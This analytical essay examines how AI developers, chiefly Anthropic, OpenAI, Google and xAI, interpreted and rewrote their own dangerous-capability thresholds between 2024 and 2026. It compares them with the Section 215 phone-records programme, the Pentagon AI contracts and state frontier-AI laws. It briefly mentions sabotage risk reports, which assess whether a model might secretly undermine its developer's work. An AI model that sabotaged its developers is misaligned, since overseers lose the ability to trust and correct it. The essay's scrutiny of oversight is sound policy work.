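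## Have developers read thresholds cautiously, or rewritten them?

OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex and began restricting Astra without proof that either model had crossed a threshold, because it could not rule out that they had. Anthropic had written the same approach into its policy in October 2024, and both companies applied it to biological weapons in 2025. A developer that read every doubtful case in its own favour would have cited the lack of proof and released those models without extra protection. The evidence from 2026 is less clear, because Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research three times in five months as its models approached it.

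### How the rule-out test works

A rule-out test requires safeguards unless the developer can show that its model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's version, which it described in May 2025, required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

The test matters most when the evidence is weak. In Heron's first trial, 12 of 100 volunteers succeeded without the model and 21 of 100 with it. The margin of error on that gap is

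1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100 + 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10,

or about ten percentage points, so the true uplift could plausibly be anything from −1 to 19 points. Suppose the developer has decided that an uplift of ten points would be significant.

| Plausible range of uplift | If someone must prove the threshold crossed | If the developer must rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 points | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
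| −1 to 19 points | No new safeguards | Safeguards |
| 12 to 25 points | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The test also changes which evidence a developer wants. If outsiders had to prove that Heron was dangerous, the developer would benefit from a trial with ten people in each group, because outsiders could prove almost nothing with a margin of about 32 points. Under a rule-out test, the same trial would oblige the developer to add safeguards. If the developer believed that Heron added only three points, it would have a reason to pay for about 185 people in each group, enough to bring the top of the range down to ten points.

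"Sufficiently far below" is still elastic, and the developer still decides when it has ruled out a danger, but not knowing whether a model is dangerous now counts against releasing it.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic first applied its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. They combine filters against dangerous requests with tighter security for the model's files. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but Opus 4 did clearly better on key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the company "could not rule out the need".

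TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic kept the option of lowering the safeguards if further testing showed that the model did not need them. It has since promised to maintain or improve the safeguards.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its use for biological threats.

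Both decisions went against the companies' immediate interests, but neither kept a product off the market. Anthropic had begun preparing ASL-3 before it knew whether Opus 4 would need it, and later wrote that it had put the safeguards in place "at reasonable costs". OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent on the day it announced the designation. These cases are good evidence that developers will accept extra engineering work and block some requests when a threshold is in doubt, but little evidence of what a company would do if the same doubt meant holding back a model for a year.

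Reading a threshold cautiously also does not guarantee that the safeguards work. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had not noticed for eleven months. The company retrospectively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only within the range it calls low.

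### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 people

The rule-out test was harder to apply to AI research. Under the policy in force at the start of 2026, a model crossed the first research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher working remotely. Anthropic would then have to write an affirmative case, a document identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

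On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Its automated tests no longer helped much, because the models passed most of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company's conclusion about the model's research abilities rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

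Those staff probably knew more than anyone else about whether Opus 4.6 could do a junior colleague's job, but they worked for the company whose duties depended on the answer. There were also only 16 of them, and even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, about one in six of their colleagues might still disagree.

The announcement also stated only that the model "does not cross" the threshold, while the test for releasing Anthropic from further duties was whether the model was "sufficiently far below" it. A model just under the threshold could meet the first description and fail the second. This may just be loose wording. But with Opus 4, Anthropic had treated doubt as a reason to apply the safeguards, whereas with Opus 4.6 it acknowledged growing doubt and still decided that the threshold did not apply.

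When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Such a report examines whether a model might secretly undermine the company's work, and it covers much of the same ground as an affirmative case. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report with the model's announcement and gave METR an unredacted copy. METR (2026) reviewed the February version and then a revision Anthropic supplied in March.

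Outsiders therefore got much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. But Anthropic abolished the threshold two weeks later, so there will never be a precedent showing what level of ability would count as replacing an entry-level researcher.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

A company that finds a threshold inconvenient can reinterpret it or change its text. Anthropic has mostly changed the text, and it began by admitting several lapses.

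When it replaced its first policy in October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of the old one:

- It had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in the policy, although one reading of the text required it to amend the policy first.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
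- It had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy required.

Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal and promised to clarify ambiguities proactively. In three of the four cases, the new policy relaxed or removed the requirement. It set the interval between full tests at six months and dropped the prescribed tests and the buffer.

SaferAI, a French organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, objected that Anthropic had replaced precise commitments with qualitative descriptions that outsiders would find harder to check. Anthropic's admission that it was three days late supports the objection, because a commitment to test "as appropriate" would have set no deadline to miss. But the same revision also introduced the rule-out test, a stricter burden of proof that led Anthropic to protect Opus 4 when the lower of its two numerical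 bars for uplift would not have required it.

The next two revisions came shortly before Anthropic released Opus 4, its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models that needed the level below. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, seven weeks before the release, saying that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

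On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote on which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new text excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

Anthropic had respectable reasons for the change. In its main scenario for biological weapons, large numbers of people gain access to an unprotected model, and a widely shared method of defeating the filters is more likely to lead to that than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. But Anthropic could have made this argument at any time, and it did so just before it had to meet the standard. Its caution in deciding that ASL-3 applied to Opus 4 looks less burdensome given that it had just reduced what ASL-3 required.

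### The end of the pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

GovAI points to a footnote in Anthropic's policy that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors were not adopting similar ones. The first version limited this exception to an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version extended it to cases where any developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. GovAI concludes that all the policy's commitments were conditional in principle, and adds that Anthropic let people believe otherwise.

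Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. For example, it moved protection of a model's files against theft by the most capable states from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it might relax if rivals were careless, and now starts with looser ones that it will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change did not weaken any protection already in place.

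Two of Anthropic's reasons were that American politics had turned against regulation and that some of the promised safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The company also considered defining its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this because it "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. A self-serving reading does just that, and Anthropic deserves credit for saying publicly that it had considered one.

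Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, attributes it partly to the pressure the earlier policy put on judgments about thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that one of the original aims was to make developers work urgently on safeguards by forbidding them to train more capable models until the safeguards were ready. He says the result was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", a passage The Midas Project quotes. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

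If he is right about the pressure, the more a threshold demands of a company, the less honestly the company will apply it. A company that must stop work when it crosses a line has a strong incentive to conclude that it hasn't crossed it. It can be more candid if it only has to write a report, but the threshold then protects the public less. GovAI accepted the change on balance, partly because Anthropic could have evaded the old commitment by arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. But GovAI still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have alerted governments in a way that a risk report cannot.

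### Redefining the research threshold

Version 3.0 also replaced the benchmark of an entry-level researcher with a much higher one. A model would now cross the research threshold when Anthropic determined that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. GovAI notes that this benchmark had previously defined the second, more dangerous level of research ability, and that Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case at either level.

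The wording also shifted the burden of proof. The threshold applied once Anthropic determined that a model *had* reached it, and the text did not mention models that the company could not show were safely below it. This removed the rule-out test from the threshold where Anthropic had found it hardest to satisfy.

Readers soon noticed that two years of progress in one could mean a doubling of AI's overall rate of improvement or only a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first meaning in April, which made the threshold harder to meet. But it also counted a doubling that the company expected, as well as one it had observed, which made the threshold easier to meet.

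Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) changed the comparison again in July. Suppose AI capabilities, on some index, used to rise by 10 points a year. Without AI tools the pace would now have fallen to 5, but with them it stays at 10. The April text compared actual progress with what would have happened without AI, giving

10 ÷ 5 = 2,

which is a doubling. The July text also compares it with the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed significantly, giving

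10 ÷ 10 = 1,

so the company has not met the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and that a constant pace may simply continue. The reasoning is sound, but the change took effect on 8 July, one week before the date for which the company's next risk report assessed its models. Its changelog does not say whether those models would have met the April definition.

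Version 3.3's revision of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is harder to classify. The old text covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new text covers models that can replace scarce, world-leading specialists, but it includes weapons merely comparable to COVID-19. A model that gave an expert-backed team useful but limited help with a far worse weapon might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. Only the new threshold covers a model that replaces the specialists needed for a weapon as deadly as COVID-19. Anthropic replaced an elastic phrase with a more concrete comparison, so biologists who disagreed about whether a model crossed the threshold might be able to settle it.

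| Version | Changes that reduced duties or made a threshold harder to meet | Changes that added duties or made a threshold easier to meet |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | No prescribed tests or sixfold buffer; less frequent full tests | Anthropic must show that a model is far enough below a threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests early | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
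| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders outside the security standard | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; higher research threshold | Regular risk reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Harder reading of "two years" of progress | Expected acceleration counts |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Model must replace scarce experts | Less extreme weapons count |
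| 3.4, July 2026 | Second comparison for research progress; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report |

### How Anthropic judged its later models

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its research had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and that it therefore had not met the threshold. METR had access to the private version of the report and, according to Zinner, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold in July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

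A factor of 1.97 is below 2, and a company may rely on the number it published. But under a rule-out test, such a narrow and uncertain margin would surely have triggered the safeguards. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's broader study put the recent speed-up at about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. After reading it, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

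Outsiders could not easily settle the point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence might help other developers move faster.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a revised filing for its stock market listing, relying on the word "expect". Two weeks earlier, the company had warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the event. It then added that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant.

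The company's decision to declare the threshold met so early counts against the suspicious view. It also fits Karnofsky's argument, because meeting the threshold now commits the company to security research, closer monitoring and published findings rather than a general pause. But METR had just published its doubts, and securities law penalises companies that mislead investors, so these lighter commitments may not have been the main reason for the early declaration.

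### Changing the text and reading around it

Google and xAI did not read their thresholds cautiously. In February 2026 Google released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked about them, Google replied that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that it had also run new ones. It did not explain why a score more than twice as high would not count as a material increase.

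xAI's case shows that a number does not prevent this. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

Nobody could have predicted either reading from the text, and neither company changed its text to match its reading. An open amendment is more useful to outsiders. Anthropic publishes its old and new policies, usually with the changes marked, so critics can see what it gave up and when. The new wording also applies to later models until the company changes it again, whereas a reading produced for one launch may not apply to the next. Critics can also help improve the text, as readers did when they found the ambiguity in "two years" of progress.

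An amendment does not help people who relied on the old promise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide what Anthropic's policy requires, also propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could loosen a threshold on the day of a launch without breaking its own rules.

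California's SB 53 adds little protection. The Midas Project points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with the law. Its main policy remains voluntary, so Anthropic can legally rewrite it.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to rewrite or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically falls short. That matches much of the record since 2024, so a company's own opinion of the danger predicts its behaviour better than its published threshold does. Mowshowitz would still like developers to honour a threshold when they think crossing it "should not count", since a commitment that binds a company only when it already agrees adds nothing to its judgement.

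## How far does the comparison with Section 215 hold?

Anthropic could rewrite a threshold that no longer suited it, but the NSA could not rewrite Section 215, so government lawyers had to persuade a court that the word "relevant" already covered the phone records. The two cases are most alike in that the interpreter had an interest in the answer, held most of the evidence and seldom faced an opponent. They differ a good deal in legal force, secrecy and who is harmed if the interpretation is wrong.

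| | Phone records under Section 215 | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the words | Congress | The developer |
| Who read them | Government lawyers, then FISC judges | The developer's staff and chief executive |
| What the reader gained | Nearly all American phone records | An earlier release or cheaper safeguards |
| Who argued the other side | Nobody until 2013 | Usually nobody before a launch; critics afterwards |
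| When the reading became public | After seven years, through a leak | Sometimes on launch day, sometimes never |
| Who relied on the ordinary meaning | Phone customers and most of Congress | Customers, governments and the wider public |
| Who could overturn it | Higher courts and Congress | The developer's board; regulators in a few places |

### A statute and a promise

Section 215 let the government compel phone companies to hand over records, and their customers could not opt out, whereas safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. A company that promises more than the law requires but reads its promise narrowly may still do more for safety than one that promised nothing. If critics treat every narrow reading as a scandal, companies may start to promise less. Anthropic's decision to write a separate, less detailed document for California's SB 53 may be an early sign of that.

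Still, other people act on these promises, and they can only rely on the ordinary meaning of the words. Governments accepted the promises at Seoul, and a customer or a new employee may choose a company partly for its safety policy.

It also matters that the developer is interpreting its own text. Congress wrote "relevant" and the government interpreted it, so judges could check the government's reading against earlier versions of the law, neighbouring statutes and what legislators had said. OpenAI explained in February 2026 that it had meant to require safeguards against misalignment only for autonomous models, and outsiders had little besides the text to check that against. Courts often resolve an ambiguity in a contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have written more clearly. No court has imposed that rule on safety frameworks, but it is a sensible one for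 outside readers to use.

### Judges and company staff

FISC judges had no stake in the phone programme, yet 14 of them signed orders under a reading of Section 215 that an appeals court later rejected. A chief executive who decides whether safeguards are sufficient has a large stake in the launch. This may suggest that company staff would do worse than the judges, but it does not prove it.

Anthropic, however, added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, and OpenAI designated Astra as Critical even though this considerably hindered its own research. The FISC, by contrast, kept to the 2006 reading of "relevant" through 34 renewals, and its independence did not help much because the judges heard only the government's side.

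The judges had power over an organization they did not belong to. When Judge Walton learned of the NSA's violations in 2009, he took away its authority to approve its own searches, and the restriction lasted six months. A safety officer who found that Heron's testers had broken the company's rules could report it, but in most companies the chief executive would then decide what to do.

AI developers compete with one another, whereas the NSA had no competitor in collecting phone records. A dozen developers have published frameworks, so when one company reads its thresholds strictly, a loose reading by another is harder to defend. But competition also gives each company a reason to release its models early.

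### A larger power and a smaller duty

The Second Circuit required clear authorisation from Congress before it would accept so large a programme. That requirement rests on the principle that officials may do only what the law authorises. Private companies, by contrast, may do whatever the law does not forbid, so a developer's lawyer could reasonably argue that an unclear duty does not bind the company. The court's reasoning therefore does not transfer directly to a safety framework.

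The comparison holds better when a developer has adopted a rule-out test, because the developer has then agreed to treat doubt as a reason for safeguards. If it later reads a threshold narrowly to avoid those safeguards, it needs the kind of justification that the government needed for reading "relevant" broadly.

The harms also differ. The phone programme took records from nearly every American every day, whether or not an analyst looked at them. If a developer reads a threshold too narrowly, the result may be no harm at all or a contribution to a rare disaster years later, and in the meantime there is no obvious victim. The ACLU could sue because it was a Verizon customer and the government had its call records. Someone who faces only a slightly higher risk of a future epidemic would find it much harder to sue.

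### Publication without correction

Outsiders could dispute OpenAI's February interpretation within days, and they can compare each version of Anthropic's policy with the last. This is an advantage over the phone programme, which was secret for seven years.

Once the reading of Section 215 that covered phone records was public, though, a court had to rule on it, and Congress soon changed the law. Nobody had to rule on OpenAI's reading, and the company released Astra without making the clarification it had promised. Even when a company's reading is public, the facts can stay private, as with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment.

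### Does the reading leave the duty anything to do?

The limiting-principle test needs adjusting to fit a safety threshold. The Second Circuit looked for a record that would fall outside "relevant". With a threshold, one has to look for a model or test result that would still trigger the duty. It has to be realistic, because any developer will agree that an unrealistic case, such as a model that let anyone make a plague at home, would count.

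Google's handling of "a material increase in performance" does badly on this test. If Deep Think could more than double an older model's benchmark score without a material increase, it is hard to think of an update that would count. Google could have set a limit by explaining that only gains in dangerous abilities count, but it did not.

OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model also comes close to failing. On the reading that best fits its conduct with Astra, OpenAI can meet the condition for ending a halt in advance by writing its standard, so it would have to stop only if a model crossed the threshold first. The July prototype may have done so, if the critics were right about its abilities, because OpenAI did not report its new security requirements until August. But OpenAI never designated the prototype Critical, so we did not learn what the halt required.

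The test also applies to numerical thresholds. No model could have reached Anthropic's fivefold threshold in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic protected the model anyway, so an unreachable threshold does not prove that the company using it is acting in bad faith.

In other disputes, outsiders can learn very little from the test. OpenAI's February reading passes easily, since it kept the safeguards against misalignment for models with both High cyber capability and autonomy, and Astra turned out to be one. But the Midas Project argued that the text also required them for GPT-5.3-Codex, and passing the test does not answer that argument. xAI's exemption for coding models passes too, because its limit on lying still applied to every other model. Yet one would expect a company trying to avoid its own limit to exempt exactly the kind of model it was about to launch. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling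 of AI progress, is clear, but that did not settle whether an uncertain estimate of 1.97 was really below it.

The test can show that nothing would trigger a duty, but it cannot show that a threshold is set in the wrong place. It worked against the government because the government's reading of "relevant" in the phone records case covered nearly everything. Suppose Heron's developer says that nine extra successes in a hundred are not significant but 15 would be. That reading has a limit, so it passes the test, and a critic who thinks five should be enough will have to argue about the danger itself. The test also applies only to a stated reading, and OpenAI gave none for the July prototype.

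### The Pentagon contracts

Critics themselves linked surveillance law to AI commitments in early 2026, during a dispute over how the US military could use AI models. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype military tools. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The department then wanted to use the models on classified networks. Anthropic insisted that the contract ban mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

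The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, citing *The Atlantic*, describes how the Pentagon's drafts kept softening its commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate", which would have let the military decide when a limit applied. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's team was ready to concede this point on the last day of talks, but another disagreement remained. According to *The New York Times*, which Techdirt quotes, the Pentagon wanted to analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing, and Anthropic wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use the company's models for this. The talks failed, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

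OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, within hours of the breakdown. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes clauses that allow use "for all lawful purposes" but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After protests, the company announced further wording on 2 March. Under this wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate" tracking, including with data bought from companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed to the new wording but not formally signed it.

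### What the critics took from surveillance law

Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, cited the Section 215 programme, among others, as evidence that a promise to obey the law does not rule out mass surveillance. The example is a good one because, from 2006 until the Second Circuit's ruling in 2015, the government could have answered any complaint by producing a FISC order that approved the collection. The government can also do some large-scale analysis without an order. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology as saying that the government may lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers, and that letting AI analyse it could amount to mass surveillance.

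Techdirt argued, in effect, that "unconstrained" lacks a limiting principle. If surveillance that follows any rule counts as constrained, the word may exclude nothing. The history of the phone programme supports this. The programme had a suspicion test and a five-year limit, so an official could truthfully have called it constrained while it collected nearly every call record in the country.

"Intentionally" raises a different problem. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) compared the word with an answer that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, gave under oath in March 2013, three months before the leak. When a senator asked whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, Clapper said no, then added, "Not wittingly."

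Intelligence agencies call their acquisition of Americans' data "incidental" when they are pursuing foreign targets, even if they know in advance that they will get it. Laperruque gives the example of a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, whose location data US Special Operations Command bought. If 1% of the users were American, the purchase covered

0.01 × 98 million = 980,000 Americans,

and the military could arguably say that it had not tracked any of them deliberately. The digital rights group EFF called such terms "weasel words".

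Section 215 is a weaker precedent here than the critics' general argument suggests. The NSA deliberately sought Americans' phone records, so OpenAI's March wording would probably have barred the phone programme, with the serious proviso that storing records must count as "surveillance". According to Laperruque, the government has long used "surveillance" to mean acquiring data, not searching it afterwards. *All Lawful Use*, a 2026 blog post by anonymous authors, reports that officials reserve "collecting" for the search and call the acquisition "gathering". An official who switched between these usages might deny having collected the data when acquiring it, and deny conducting surveillance when searching it.

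The post also describes a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, which resembles a safety framework more closely than Section 215 does. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate", which the government has called "a flexible term". The department wrote the directive, interprets it, can amend it and wants to use the weapons it covers. A developer is in much the same position with its own framework.

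### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's case rested on more than wording. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it kept full control of its technical safeguards, and that its own cleared staff would be involved. It could therefore check for itself whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits, and could end the contract if not. It added that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the models without a new agreement. OpenAI addressed the risk that the government might loosen the rules by arguing that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing.

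Barak (2026), an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defended the agreement in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He thought critics were paying too much attention to the legal language and too little to how the company would monitor use. He argued that safeguards could prevent mass surveillance without catching every query, because it needs a great many of them. Commenters replied that surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis, and that a contract is meant for when the parties' shared understanding breaks down.

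OpenAI's best argument is that it runs the model and can refuse a request, whereas phone companies had no way to limit what the NSA did with their records once they had handed them over. The legal part of its defence is less convincing. *All Lawful Use* points out that the clause permitting "all lawful purposes" refers to applicable law without fixing a date, so what it permits may change with the law. The department's opinion that mass surveillance is illegal also gives little assurance if the department itself decides what counts as mass surveillance.

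### What happened to the contracts

Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract could settle these questions. In September The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, published documents from a freedom of information lawsuit that include parts of the contract. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February contains a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Google and xAI documents released so far have no such section. This is a point in OpenAI's favour, although outsiders cannot judge what the oversight amounts to. OpenAI said its signed agreement contains the limits it had announced. The amendment predates the wording added in March, so it cannot show whether that wording is in force.

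Another document called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". If that clause were binding, it would undercut OpenAI's claim to control its own safeguards. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that OpenAI said the clause came from a Pentagon draft it had rejected. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this within hours. OpenAI may well be right, but for a time the government's own lawyer could not reliably say which text was in force.

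Anthropic took its dispute to court, and in August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to block functions the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It thereby gave weight to the Pentagon's own view of what the contract allowed. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued in November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed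 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

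## What could keep a threshold from being read to suit the developer?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that penalise large AI developers for breaking their own published frameworks. None of these laws defines words such as "significantly" or appoints anyone to decide what they mean before a model is released. A court could decide after release if a state attorney general sued, but the developer would have written the disputed text and could rewrite it for the next model.

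### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a safety framework from companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds and reviews of whether its safeguards are adequate.

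The law sets no minimum for any of these. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project complained to Fortune in February about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company may adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and does not lie about it. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to prefer elastic terms, because it is easier to catch a company breaking a precise promise than a vague one.

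A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". The developer does not need approval for the change, so it could loosen a threshold on the day of a launch and explain why up to 30 days later.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. It exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity does not excuse an absurd reading. The exception covers only statements. Suppose Heron's developer announces that it followed its framework because nine extra successes in a hundred were not significant, and a court later finds this reading wrong but reasonable. The exception would protect the announcement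 but not the failure to add safeguards, because the penalties section has no good-faith exception for breaking the framework itself.

SB 53 does not give the developer the final say on what its framework means. But only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and no state office can rule on a company's wording in advance. A court also has little basis for rejecting the developer's reading if the framework says a threshold is met when the chief executive thinks it is.

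Staff who handle catastrophic risks may report suspected violations to the Attorney General, and the company is barred from retaliating. Such reports could matter a lot when terms are elastic, because outsiders seldom learn how a panel interpreted a threshold or which other interpretations it considered.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own practices while empowering government to verify their claims. Officials can verify from the records that a trial had 200 volunteers, but they must decide what "significant" means before they can verify that the uplift was not "significant".

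### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, but it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles its thresholds. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the act. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

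The new office could arguably decide that a threshold with no stated baseline is not described "in detail". It may also consider further publication requirements, which might include a duty to publish interpretations. The act does not expressly let the office rule on what a company's own terms mean.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
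| Explanation of material changes | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who besides the developer examines compliance | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | Attorney General and a yearly auditor |

Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer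 has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its framework. The report must describe any material deviation and the developer's reasons for it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

An auditor must interpret "significantly help" to report on compliance with it, but the Illinois act does not stop the auditor from using the developer's interpretation. An auditor who checks only whether staff applied that interpretation consistently could approve a very loose threshold every year. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and an audit may come many months after the release it examines.

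Members of the public will not be able to sue as the ACLU did over phone records. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations. California's law does not expressly bar them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

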